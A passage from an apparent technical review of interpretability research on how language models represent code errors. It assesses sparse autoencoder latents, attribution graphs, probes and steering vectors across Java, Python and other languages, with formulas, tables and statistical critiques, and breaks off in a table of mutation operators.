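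So a high rank shows that a latent is sensitive to the tokens the programmer edited. To find out whether it is sensitive to errors, one could run the same ranking on harmless edits, such as renaming a variable or tidying up a loop. If a latent changes as much on these edits as on bug fixes, it is responding to edits in general rather than to errors.

The paper presents two latents individually. One is number 6111 in GPT-2 Small, but its layer isn't stated. The GPT-2 collection the paper cites has a separate dictionary for every layer, so anyone who wanted to check this latent against other code would first have to guess the layer.

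The other is latent 1987 in Gemma, at layer 0, which here means after the model's first block. One round of attention is enough to recognize short phrases, but very unlikely to be enough to determine that a function should return the database's name without the slash. That would require inferring the function's purpose and then comparing the code with it, and one block leaves hardly any room for sequential steps. If latent 1987 separates buggy functions from repaired ones, it is probably because certain tokens or phrases are more common in one group.

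Melo and colleagues read the early layers more favourably. They trained forests on layer 0 of each model and measured each latent's importance, meaning its share of the forest's success at sorting the training functions. In Gemma, a few latents account for most of the importance, while in GPT-2 it is spread more evenly. They take this as evidence that Gemma's early layers encode "more salient and expressive code semantics". But importance scores always add up to one, even for a forest that does no better than chance on new functions, and Gemma's pattern would also appear if the forest relied on a few tokens that distinguish the buggy training functions from the fixed ones.

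They come close to this objection in their caveats, where they cite a finding by Heap and colleagues that dictionaries trained on randomly initialized models, which have learned nothing, can yield latents that look about as interpretable as those from trained models. They accept that their classifiers may therefore reflect superficial patterns in the input. Repeating the experiment on a randomly initialized GPT-2 would directly test how much of the score depends on what GPT-2 learned in training.

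### What the F1 scores are worth

The datasets consist of pairs, so half of the functions are buggy, and a rule that flags every function gets an F1 of 0.667. The paper shows accuracy in a chart, but on balanced data the F1 score already narrows it down. If a classifier flags a share $r$ of the buggy functions and a share $f$ of the repaired ones, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + f}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + r - f}{2}$$

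and it follows that

$$2 - \frac{1}{F_1} \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2 - F_1}$$

The lower end applies to a classifier that catches every bug but raises many false alarms, and the upper end applies to one that raises no false alarms. The table assumes the test set is a balanced fifth of each dataset.

| Dataset | Model behind the score | F1 | Accuracy it allows | Pairs in the test set |
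|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub-Bug Java | Gemma | 0.89 | 88–90% | 18 |
| Defects4J | GPT-2 Small | 0.76 | 68–81% | About 98 |
| HumanEval | Gemma | 0.67 | 51–75% | About 32 |

The HumanEval score is practically the same as that of the rule that flags everything. The classifier may still have some ability to tell buggy code from correct code, but an F1 of 0.67 is compatible with an accuracy of either 75% or 51%. HumanEval has the cleanest bugs of the datasets because each was made by deliberately breaking a correct program.

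The best score comes from the smallest test set, which has 18 pairs, or 36 functions. An F1 of 0.89 means the forest got four of them wrong, and one mistake more or fewer would move the score by two or three points. The 95% confidence interval for 32 correct out of 36 is about 75% to 96%. Guessing would get 32 or more right about once in a million tries, so luck is not a serious explanation, even though the researchers tried many combinations of layer and $k$. But the test set is too small to support a claim that this dataset is easier than Defects4J by any particular amount.

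GPT-2's 0.76 on Defects4J is harder to dismiss as noise, which makes it more puzzling. GPT-2 Small can barely write a working function, so it would be surprising if it could identify what is wrong with a method plausible enough for experienced developers to accept into a mature Java library. It still supports a fairly good classifier, which suggests that the classifier doesn't depend on identifying the bug.

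The classifier may instead rely on patterns in how developers repair code. Repairs often add a check for `null` or an extra condition, so functions with few such checks are more likely to be the "before" version. A bug can be planted by swapping an operator, without changing the function's length or style. A classifier that relies on missing checks should therefore do well on the two datasets of real repairs and poorly on HumanEval's planted bugs, which matches the order of the scores. This is only a guess from three scores, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

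A model's familiarity with the text is another possible signal. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that code models assign to buggy and fixed versions of Java code, and some of their measures favoured the fixed version. A latent that tracks how predictable the text is could therefore help separate the versions without representing errors. Defects4J has been public since 2014, so a model may also have seen some of the repaired functions in training.

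### Comparisons with other classifiers

Melo and colleagues compare the forests with a word-frequency classifier and three small transformers that they fine-tuned for the task: GraphCodeBERT, a model trained on code, and two sizes of ModernBERT, a general-purpose model. The consistent advantage they claim is over the fine-tuned models. Gemma's forests beat them on all three datasets, in both F1 and accuracy.

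On HumanEval, the fine-tuned models therefore scored below 0.67, no better than flagging every function. They are weak baselines, probably because they had so little training data. Four fifths of GitHub-Bug Java is only 72 pairs, and the networks have over a hundred million weights. A random forest with a few selected inputs works much better on small datasets, whatever those inputs represent.

The paper doesn't compare its results with a simple classifier on the model's raw activations, which would show whether the dictionary helps. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a separate study with a similar title, tested latents as classifier inputs under four difficult conditions: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. Simple methods that used no dictionary did as well. The dictionaries may therefore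 contribute nothing to the Java results, and the same information may be just as easy to read directly from GPT-2 and Gemma.

### Differences within pairs and differences between functions

The ranking compares two versions of the same function, while the forest classifies each function on its own. A latent can therefore rank every pair correctly and still be useless for classifying single functions. Suppose a latent's strengths are 10, 40 and 70 on three repaired functions and 11, 41 and 71 on their buggy versions. Its strength is always higher on the buggy version, but no threshold separates the two groups, because the functions differ from each other far more than the versions do. With 100 evenly spaced pairs like these, the AUROC would be 0.505.

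Melo later found a similar result with security vulnerabilities. *SAE Java Bug Detection*, on Melo's GitHub account (rufimelo99), describes a project that used 2,493 pairs of vulnerable and secure code and a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The difference between the average activations of the two groups gives a direction, and the vulnerable version lies further along it in 87–88% of pairs over most of the layers tested. The same direction has an AUROC of about 0.50 when used to classify individual samples. A trained probe on the last token does no better (0.447–0.538), but averaging the activations over all tokens raises the AUROC to 0.600–0.647.

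This project also recorded which version of the code activates each latent more strongly. It counts 12,588 latents that are more active on secure code and 3,445 that are more active on vulnerable code, and the first group is larger at all eight layers tested. rufimelo99 concludes that vulnerable code is marked mainly by weaker activity in latents for defensive constructs, such as input checks. A ranking by absolute difference would select those latents, but they are the opposite of code error latents because they are most active when the protection is present.

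These results don't overturn the Java scores, because they cover only vulnerabilities, a special class of bug, and come from Qwen2.5 rather than GPT-2 or Gemma. But they make the missing-check explanation more plausible. They also show that the sign, which the Java paper's ranking leaves out, is worth reporting.

### Moving a classifier from one dataset to another

To test whether their classifiers generalize, Melo and colleagues trained each on one dataset and ran it on the others. They measured the relative change in F1:

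$$\Delta = \frac{F_1(\text{target}) - F_1(\text{source})}{F_1(\text{source})}$$

They treat a value near zero as a sign of strong transfer and a large negative value as a sign that the classifier learned something specific to its source.

The trouble with this measure is that a rule with no information transfers perfectly. Flagging every function gives the same F1 on every balanced dataset, so its $\Delta$ is exactly zero. A real classifier that loses all its skill in the move and ends up flagging everything looks better or worse depending only on where it started:

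| Source | F1 on the source | Change if the classifier ends up flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub-Bug Java (Gemma) | 0.89 | −25% |
| Defects4J (GPT-2 Small) | 0.76 | −12% |
| HumanEval (Gemma) | 0.67 | −0.5% |

These percentages come from the formula, not from the paper's results, but they provide a baseline for interpreting those results. A 12% drop for a classifier trained on Defects4J would look moderate but could mean that nothing transferred, while a classifier trained on HumanEval would show almost no drop even if nothing transferred.

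Classifiers built on GPT-2's latents lose more performance than the fine-tuned models do when moved to HumanEval. In the other combinations, the latent-based classifiers perform about as well as the fine-tuned models, and they do better when moved from HumanEval to GitHub-Bug Java. Gemma's classifiers are more consistent across datasets than GPT-2's, which the researchers take as a sign that Gemma's latents capture meaning more than the quirks of a dataset. They also acknowledge that performance drops noticeably between some pairs of datasets, even though all of them are in Java.

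The move from HumanEval to GitHub-Bug Java is the least informative of the successes, because its starting point is so low. GPT-2's poor performance on HumanEval is more interesting, and is what one would expect if the classifier had learned the habits of developers repairing real projects, since HumanEval's bugs were planted. But HumanEval also consists of short exercises that look quite unlike methods from large libraries, so the difference in style could also explain the result. Changing only the type of bug or only the style of code would show which is responsible, for instance by planting bugs by hand in the repaired Defects4J functions.

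These transfer scores are for whole classifiers, so they cannot show whether any single latent generalizes. A forest can transfer because one latent works on every dataset, or because it contains different latents that work on different datasets. The paper does not track latent 6111, latent 1987 or any other latent from one dataset to another. A simple test would be to choose a latent and its sign on Defects4J, then measure its AUROC on the other two datasets without adjusting anything.

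In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied transfer across datasets in Gemma 2 for a different concept, whether a question is answerable. Within a domain, the probes they trained on the residual stream outperformed the latents. A similar probe for Java bugs would show whether a weak transfer result comes from the latents or from the model, which may not represent what real and planted bugs have in common.

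## Several programming languages compared: what models share between them

The studies of Python problems and Java functions each cover one programming language. The only code error latent with a result across languages is from Claude 3 Sonnet, and it fired on the same typo in Python, C and Scheme. Larger comparisons use attribution graphs, probes, directions or neurons instead of single latents.

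### Turning a line of code into a graph

In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's internal computation is structured differently when the code it writes is wrong. They had the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B solve MBPP problems in Python, C++ and Java, and built an attribution graph for each line of the solutions. An attribution graph maps which internal components contributed to an output, and through which other components.

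To build one, they replace the part of each layer that contains its neurons with a transcoder and run the model on the task and the code so far. Every transcoder latent that is active on some token becomes a node. So do the input tokens, up to ten likely next tokens, and "error nodes", which stand for whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. (These are errors of the transcoder, not of the program.) An arrow from node $i$ to a later node $j$ has the weight

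$$w_{ij} = a_i \left(\mathbf{v}_j^{\text{in}} \cdot J_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_i^{\text{out}}\right)$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of node $i$, $\mathbf{v}_i^{\text{out}}$ is the direction it writes to the residual stream, and $\mathbf{v}_j^{\text{in}}$ is the direction that node $j$ reads. The matrix $J_{ij}$ describes what happens to the signal on the way. The method keeps attention patterns and normalization as they were in the original run, so that contributions simply add up. If a latent has a strength of 5 and each unit adds 0.4 to the input of another latent, the arrow between them has a weight of 2. Finally, the researchers remove nodes with little influence on the predicted tokens.

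The classifier's input is a list of figures that summarize the graph. Some describe the graph's size and the model's confidence, such as the number of active latents and the probability of the most likely next token. Others describe how strongly the latents fire, how many remain in each layer, and how much influence passes through error nodes. The rest describe the graph's shape: how densely the nodes connect, whether the graph falls into separate pieces, whether a few nodes act as bottlenecks, and how short the route from input to output is. The classifier is a set of boosted decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of those before it, and it outputs the probability that the line is correct.

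None of these figures identifies a particular latent. The classifier could do well even if Gemma had no code error latent, and if there were one, it would be one node among up to 8,192.

An individual latent appears only in a case study. Gemma wrote a binary search with the line `high = mid` where it needed `high = mid - 1`. When it searches for 0 in the list `[1, 3]`, this program sets `high` to 0 and then repeats the same step forever. He and colleagues traced the line to a latent in the middle layers that they describe as a "greedy matching" heuristic. When they set that latent to zero, Gemma wrote the correct line. This latent seems to cause a mistake rather than detect one. The paper doesn't compare the result with switching off other latents, and the result covers only Python.

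### Scores within each language

GPT-4o labelled every line as correct or wrong without running any tests. Its instructions were to label the first line that violates the task's requirements, and every line after it, as wrong. Lines near the end of a program are therefore more likely to be labelled wrong, whatever they contain.

The number of active latents also grows as a program gets longer, because the count covers every token so far. This count is one of the classifier's inputs, and in the paper's plots it differs between correct and wrong lines by about half a standard deviation. The classifier might therefore be partly estimating how far into the program a line is.

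A made-up example shows how much that could matter. Suppose all programs have ten lines, the first mistake is equally likely to fall on any line, and every line after it counts as wrong. The last column gives the AUROC for predicting which lines are wrong from the line number alone, if the share of wrong lines matches the real data.

| Language | Labelled lines | Share wrong | AUROC of the graph classifier | AUROC of the line number in the example |
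|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,447 | 18.4% | 0.799 | 0.68 |
| C++ | 3,423 | 33.2% | 0.722 | 0.72 |
| Java | 3,126 | 38.3% | 0.681 | 0.74 |

The last column is only a rough guide because real programs vary in length, but the paper reports no such baseline. It reports comparisons with methods that use the model's output probabilities or the path of its hidden states, and the best of these reach 0.514 in Python, 0.591 in C++ and 0.575 in Java.

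Even the Python score is too low for a practical alarm, because catching 95% of the wrong lines would also mean flagging 78% of the correct ones. He and colleagues report that the AUROC in Python rises to about 0.92 for programs of 30 lines, which they attribute to richer activations, but line position could produce the same rise. The figure is also hard to reconcile with their setup, which skips prompts over 550 characters, because 30 lines fit within that limit only if they average about 18 characters each.

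### Training in one language and testing in another

Good scores in three languages don't show that the signal is the same in all three, since each classifier could rely on a different pattern. He and colleagues did test this directly, by training a classifier on one language and running it on the others:

| Tested on | Trained on Python | Trained on Java | Trained on C++ | Best method without graphs |
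|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.799 | 0.554 | 0.532 | 0.514 |
| Java | 0.622 | 0.681 | 0.587 | 0.575 |
| C++ | 0.571 | 0.593 | 0.722 | 0.591 |

The classifiers' average AUROC is 0.734 within a language and 0.577 across languages, so only about a third of the lead over chance remains after transfer. This supports a much weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that code errors show "universal structural pathologies". Its claim that the transferred classifiers consistently beat the alternatives holds for the simplest baseline, the probability of the most likely token, which all six beat. It does not hold for the best method without graphs, which on C++ does better than the classifier trained on Python and only 0.002 worse than the one trained on Java.

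The exception is a classifier trained on Python and tested on Java, which keeps about two thirds of the lead that a classifier trained on Java has. A classifier trained on Java does not transfer as well to Python.

The poor transfer is evidence that line position is not the whole explanation. Later lines are more likely to be wrong in all three languages, so a classifier that had learned only this pattern should transfer fairly well, unless its graph-size thresholds suit only one language. Whatever else the classifiers learned seems to be mostly language-specific.

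### A stricter transfer test with probes

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, ran a better-controlled version with larger models. They took 454 LiveCodeBench problems that exist in Python, C++ and Java, and had Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b write ten solutions to each. They used tests to determine which solutions were correct. They split the problems into training and test sets the same way for every language, so a probe trained on the Python version of a problem was never tested on the C++ version.

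The main setup prompts the model with its own solution and a question about whether it is correct, then reads the hidden state just before the answer. One method is a probe on that whole state. Another takes the difference between the states for a passing and a failing solution to the same problem, repeats this for many problems, and keeps the single direction along which the differences vary most. The baseline is the probability that the model answers "Yes".

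| Model | Method | AUROC in the same language | AUROC in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Single direction | 0.807 | 0.799 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probability of "Yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Single direction | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probability of "Yes" | 0.696 | 0.691 |

The single direction in Qwen performs almost as well when the programming language changes, which is the best result for a shared direction in any of these experiments. The same method fails in gpt-oss, where it performs worse than the model's own stated judgement.

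But most of the signal is about the problem rather than the code. Campos and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen's state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and it reached 0.891 in the same language. A probe can therefore transfer across languages by recognizing hard problems, without detecting any errors.

Comparing solutions to the same problem removes this effect. The score is then the probability that a correct solution ranks above a faulty one for the same problem. At the last token of the code, Qwen scores 0.620 in the language of the training examples and 0.627 in another language, while gpt-oss scores 0.781 and 0.623. Over half of gpt-oss's margin above the chance score of 0.5 therefore seems tied to the language of the training examples. Across languages, both models score about 0.62, which is better than chance but far too low to choose between solutions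 reliably.

These scores cover all failures together, so they leave open whether the part that transfers comes from crashes, wrong answers or both.

### Steering type predictions from Python to TypeScript

Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, ran an earlier experiment on directions that tested whether an intervention transfers. They studied type annotations, which state what kind of value a variable holds, as in `width: float`, and are optional in both Python and TypeScript. They removed one annotation from a real file and had StarCoderBase, a code model, fill the gap.

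The experiment began with missing type annotations that the model filled in correctly. Each file was then edited step by step, by renaming variables or types or deleting other annotations, until the model gave a wrong answer. These edits did not change what the program does. In one Python file, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` was enough to make the model predict `Repository` instead of `dict`.

Each success and its edited version form a pair, $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$. The steering vector at layer $\ell$ is the average difference between their activations at the last token:

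$$\mathbf{t}_\ell = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ A_\ell(x_i^+) - A_\ell(x_i^-) \right]$$

Adding $\mathbf{t}_\ell$ while the model reads another edited file should push it back towards the correct answer. The test programs were not used to build the vectors, and they include only cases that the model gets wrong, so accuracy without steering is zero. The table gives results for the version with a billion parameters. Each cell lists accuracy with a vector from the same language, a vector from the other language, and a random vector.

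| Edits that misled the model | Tested on Python | Tested on TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | 0.24 / 0.24 / 0.17 | 0.29 / 0.20 / 0.26 |
| Rename types | 0.90 / 0.85 / 0.10 | 0.75 / 0.77 / 0.11 |
| Remove annotations | 0.48 / 0.38 / 0.20 | 0.41 / 0.36 / 0.31 |
| Rename types and variables | 0.56 / 0.38 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.55 / 0.09 |
| Rename types, remove annotations | 0.60 / 0.60 / 0.11 | 0.63 / 0.64 / 0.11 |
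| Rename variables, remove annotations | 0.39 / 0.26 / 0.18 | 0.30 / 0.36 / 0.22 |
| All edits | 0.36 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.51 / 0.34 / 0.11 |

On average, TypeScript vectors correct 43% of the Python mistakes, compared with 50% for Python's own vectors and 15% for random ones. Python vectors correct 46% of the TypeScript mistakes, compared with 48% for TypeScript's own vectors and 17% for random ones. How well the vectors transfer depends heavily on the edit. Transfer is almost complete for renamed types, but for renamed variables in TypeScript, Python's vector does worse than a random one.

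Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the model has a mechanism for predicting types that works across languages, and that the vectors reactivate it. But the vectors may simply cancel the effect of strange names. The paper's examples use placeholders like `Type0` and `__tmp0`, and if the TypeScript files contained similar names, a vector could transfer between languages by countering their effect.

The edited programs are all correct and only the model makes a mistake, so the vectors are not error directions in the way a code error latent is. A shared mechanism for types could still help a model detect type errors in several languages, but it would also need each language's rules. For example, `"3" + 4` is an error in Python but not in JavaScript or in TypeScript, which inherits JavaScript's behavior.

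### Neurons that belong to one language

If a model used separate neurons for every programming language, a shared error latent would be surprising. Three studies measured how much of a model the languages share, by counting neurons rather than latents.

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, fed code in eleven languages, along with English text, to Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B. For each neuron, they recorded how often it was active in each language, scaled these rates to add up to one, and computed the entropy

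$$H = -\sum_{z} p_z \log p_z$$

A neuron that is active only on Go has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active in all twelve languages has an entropy of $\log 12 \approx 2.48$. The researchers then switched off low-entropy neurons and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in each language. In Llama 3.1, this mostly hurt prediction in the neurons' own language. The damage was much less selective for Java and C#, so they could not identify neurons specific to those two. Llama 3.1 also represents programs in Java and C# most similarly to the same programs in other languages. In CodeLlama, which is Llama 2 trained further, mainly on code, the method worked well only for English.

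The result for Java depends on the method. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, applied the entropy method to five languages in the same Llama model and found it unreliable. They replaced it with a score that also considers whether the neuron matters:

$$S_{n,L} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} |a_{nk}|\,|g_{nk}|$$

Here $a_{nk}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on the $k$-th of $K$ code samples in language $L$, and $g_{nk}$ measures how much a small change in that activation would affect the model's prediction loss. A neuron belongs to a language if its score for that language is at least 1.5 times its score for any other language. The table shows the percentage of problems for which at least one of three attempts passes the tests.

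| Neurons switched off in Llama 3.1 8B | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| 1,693 Java neurons, entropy method | 45.0 | 51.5 | 47.8 | 33.9 | 49.5 |
| 1,008 Java neurons, new score | 43.3 | 27.4 | 45.1 | 35.3 | 45.7 |
| 1,008 random neurons | 36.0 | 51.2 | 45.7 | 27.4 | 36.6 |
| 12,087 universal neurons, new score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
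| 12,087 random neurons | 14.6 | 16.5 | 21.3 | 8.0 | 12.4 |

With the new score, Java does have neurons of its own, and losing them nearly halves the model's success in Java while barely affecting Python. The earlier failure to find them therefore says more about the entropy method than about Java. (Yin and colleagues did not test C#.)

The universal neurons, under 0.9% of the total, are active in all five languages, and the model solves no problems without them. This is evidence that the languages share mechanisms for writing code. It doesn't show whether any of those mechanisms detect errors, because a model that can no longer produce code would fail for many reasons besides an inability to detect errors.

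The overlap between languages also varies by model. Switching off Python's neurons in Llama cuts the JavaScript score from 40.9 to 9.2, but doing the same in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lowers it only from 98.2 to 97.0.

### Loops in Python and loops in Rust

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared individual constructs in Python and Rust, using two other code models. To find neurons specific to `for` loops, Wilam wrote many prompts that contain a loop but differ in everything else, and kept the neurons that were active on all of them. Wilam then removed the neurons that also responded to prompts with the word "for" in a comment, a string or a variable name. The sharing score for two such sets, $A$ in Python and $B$ in Rust, is the size of their overlap divided by the size of the smaller set.

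| Construct | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration | 34.0% | 52.5% |
| Loop control | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Branching | 27.1% | 51.7% |
| Return | 17.7% | 50.3% |
| Type definition | 14.6% | 43.4% |
| Module import | 12.9% | 25.0% |
| Function definition | 3.8% | 14.9% |

Both models share most for iteration and least for function definitions, which start with `def` in Python and `fn` in Rust. Wilam counts anything above 10% as shared, so function definition in Qwen is the only failure. The threshold would mean more with a baseline for chance. Two unrelated sets in a layer of $N$ neurons overlap too, and the expected score is

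$$\frac{\max(|A|, |B|)}{N}$$

If a layer had 4,000 neurons and the sets contained 400 and 800, chance alone would give a 20% overlap. DeepSeek's higher scores could therefore partly reflect larger sets.

The low score for function definitions is relevant to how a model detects undefined names. To detect that `rihgt` is undefined, a model has to compare it with the names that the function's definition introduces. If Qwen processes `def` and `fn` with different neurons, a latent for undefined names would have to depend on different neurons in each language. One latent could still work in both, because different neurons can write to the same direction in the residual stream.

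### Comparing latents directly

In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used latents from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope to find the same program in seven programming languages, but they did not study errors. They described each program by its active latents, giving rare latents more weight. On the benchmark's ranking score, where higher is better, the latents of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.464, compared with 0.454 for the model's ordinary activations and 0.468 for simple word matching. With Llama 3.1 8B, the latents did slightly worse than the ordinary activations.

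Word matching works so well because the programs keep the same variable names in every language. Latents for those names would be enough to match two versions of a program, so the result is only weak evidence that latents for programming concepts carry over between languages. A simple test would be to give each version its own random variable names.

### Why a shared error latent is plausible but unproven

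An error latent can build on representations that a model shares between programming languages. An off-by-one error, for example, is a mismatch between the range a loop covers and the range it should cover. If a model represents loops in Python and Rust in much the same way, it could use the same computation to detect that mismatch in both.

The rarity of a mistake also favours a shared latent over a separate one for each language. Suppose a mistake makes up one in ten million training tokens in each of ten languages. Each separate latent would represent something that rare, but a shared latent would represent something ten times as common, at one in a million. Templeton and colleagues' estimate for ordinary words suggests that Anthropic's smallest dictionary has an even chance of including a concept at about that frequency.

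The sparsity penalty can have the opposite effect by favouring one latent for "error in Python" over separate latents for Python and for errors, as in the toy dictionary with `rihgt`. The model could therefore have an error direction shared across languages even if its dictionary has a separate error latent for each language.

A model could also have shared representations of loops and types across languages but not of errors. The same universal neurons support correct and faulty code, and whether code is faulty can depend on rules that differ between languages. The neuron experiments measured how models represent or write code, not how they respond to mistakes in it. The direct tests of correctness found at most a weak signal shared across languages.

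### Where in the model to look

A model's early layers have to parse each language's grammar, and its last layers have to produce that language's exact tokens. In Llama 3.1, Kargaran and colleagues found that neurons specific to one programming language are mostly in the top three layers. The middle layers can best represent what a program does independently of how it is written.

Yin and colleagues looked for such a region by measuring, at each layer, how similar a model's activations for a program were to its activations for a copy with randomly named variables and for versions in other languages. They also trained a probe to predict each token's grammatical role. Similarity was high in the middle layers, where the probe performed worst, and they call these "concept layers". Activations from these layers also worked best for recognizing programs with the same function, with an F1 of 0.823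 in Llama and about 0.86 in Qwen.

| Model | Layers of interest | Approximate depth | What the layers are best at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8–15 of 32 | 25–47% | Similarity across languages |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 31–43 of 64 | 48–67% | Similarity across languages |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 17–19 of 28 | 61–68% | Neurons specific to a construct |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 6–7 of 32 | 19–22% | Neurons specific to a construct |

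The last two rows come from Wilam and use a different measure, but they show that "the middle" can refer to different depths. Searching only halfway up DeepSeek would miss the layers where its constructs stand out most.

The best layer may also depend on the kind of error. Grammatical detail is hardest to read in the concept layers, so a latent for missing parentheses might be easier to find in earlier layers. The concept layers are a better place to start looking for logical errors, which depend on what the program does. Llama Scope already has dictionaries for layers 8 to 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, but its two latents labelled as errors in programming contexts are at layers 17 and 22. An experiment could plant the same mistake in matching Python, Java and C++ programs, choose a latent using only the Python versions, and check at every layer whether it also fires on the Java and C++ versions.

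## Python programs with one planted fault: whether logical errors have a common signal

One task in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, asks for a function that shifts the digits of a number to the right and wraps them around. If the shift is larger than the number of digits, the function should return the digits in reverse. GPT-4o's solution looked roughly like this:

```python
def circular_shift(x, shift):
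    digits = str(x)
    if shift >= len(digits):
        return digits[::-1]
    return digits[-shift:] + digits[:-shift]
```

In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) illustrate how small a model's mistake can be with a solution whose third line has `>=` where it should have `>`. Shifting 12 by two places should give "12" again, but this function gives "21". The code runs, and a reader who hasn't seen the task can't find the mistake, because `>=` would be right if the task said "at least as large as".

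Logical errors like this one are therefore the hardest test of whether error signals generalize across kinds of error. The studies closest to such a test use directions instead of latents. A direction draws on a layer's whole hidden state, so these results are only indirect evidence about error latents.

### A direction from correct and failing solutions

Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a correctness direction in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral, Qwen2.5-Coder, OpenCoder and CodeLlama. For each training task, they gave the model the task with a correct solution and, separately, with a failing one, without indicating in the prompts which was which. They subtracted one hidden state from the other at the last token, centred the differences at zero, and took the direction along which they varied most. They used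 labelled examples to determine which end of the direction meant "correct", and a separate set of tasks to choose the layer.

To test the direction, the researchers gave the model four solutions to a new task, only one of which passes the tests, and picked the one furthest along the direction. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In one task, the function should add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and a failing solution steps through the odd positions instead. CodeLlama assigns this solution a higher probability than the correct one, but the correct one is further along the direction.

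The best accuracy for each model and benchmark ranged from 41% to 63%. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that call libraries such as numpy and pandas. On this benchmark, directions from its own tasks reached 50–56% accuracy, while asking the models to rate each solution's correctness gave at most 41%. Ribeiro and Devanbu leave open whether the models understand the code's logic or recognize surface patterns that tend to accompany correct code.

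A direction could do well on this test by detecting surface patterns, because the correct candidate is always the benchmark's reference solution and the other three always come from other language models. On BigCodeBench, choosing the candidate with the highest average probability finds the correct one only 5–6% of the time, far less often than guessing would. The reference solutions must therefore look quite different from code that models write, and a direction could find them by picking the candidate least like the others.

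Ribeiro and Devanbu also had each model generate ten solutions per task and used the direction to choose among them. This removes the difference in origin, because all ten solutions come from the same model. On BigCodeBench, the direction from that benchmark's tasks chose a working solution less often than random selection did in all four models. The gaps were small (3 to 8 tasks out of 367), but the direction showed no sign of its earlier advantage. On HumanEval, the direction clearly beat random selection in Qwen (85.1% against 64.5%), slightly beat it in Mistral, matched it in CodeLlama and did worse than it in OpenCoder.

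### Two ways to build the direction

The follow-up, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, asks how much the result depends on such choices. It compares two ways of turning pairs of hidden states into a direction. The mean difference is the average over correct programs minus the average over faulty ones:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{h}_j^{\text{correct}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{h}_j^{\text{faulty}}$$

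The principal component is the method of the earlier study. With $\boldsymbol{\delta}_j$ for the difference between the two hidden states in pair $j$, and $\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$ for the average of these, it is

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{PC}} = \arg\max_{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert = 1} \; \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left[(\boldsymbol{\delta}_j - \bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}) \cdot \mathbf{v}\right]^2$$

Suppose the hidden state has two entries, one for correctness and one for the program's length, and the differences in three pairs are $(2, 5)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(2, -5)$. The mean difference is $(2, 0)$, which reflects only correctness. Because the difference in length varies most between pairs, the first principal component is $(0, 1)$, which reflects only length. Centring makes this problem worse when every subtraction runs in the same order, since it removes what the pairs have in common. But the mean difference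 also keeps anything else that differs systematically between the two groups, including where the programs came from.

Ribeiro and colleagues used 576 configurations: every combination of the two methods, two places to read the hidden state (the last token, or the average over the response), three prompts for building the direction, two prompts for testing it, three sources of training pairs, two benchmarks and the same four models.

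No configuration was best everywhere. The mean difference was generally better than the principal component on both benchmarks, but the best options for the other settings depended on the benchmark. With neutral prompts, averaging over the response gave 71–77% on BigCodeBench, compared with 48–54% at the last token. On HumanEval, the last token was better (65–75%, against 50–64% for averaging).

The 71–77% result is far above the original range, but this setup is also well suited to detecting a program's origin, because style is spread over all the tokens. The source of the training pairs accounted for 75% of the variation in accuracy on BigCodeBench, compared with 18% on HumanEval.

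### How to plant a logical error

An independent failing attempt differs from a reference solution in variable names, structure and length as well as in the fault. To isolate the fault, Ribeiro and colleagues used 20 rules, called mutation operators, to make faulty copies of the reference solutions, called mutants. Each operator makes one small edit to the program's syntax tree, so the result is always grammatical. The generator also checks types. For example, it doesn't replace `+` with `-` between two strings, because that would immediately raise an error in Python.

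Here is how some of the operators would change a function that adds the whole numbers from 1 to `n`:

```python
def sum_to(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        total += i
    return total
```

| Operator | Changed line | Result for `n = 5` |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 15 |
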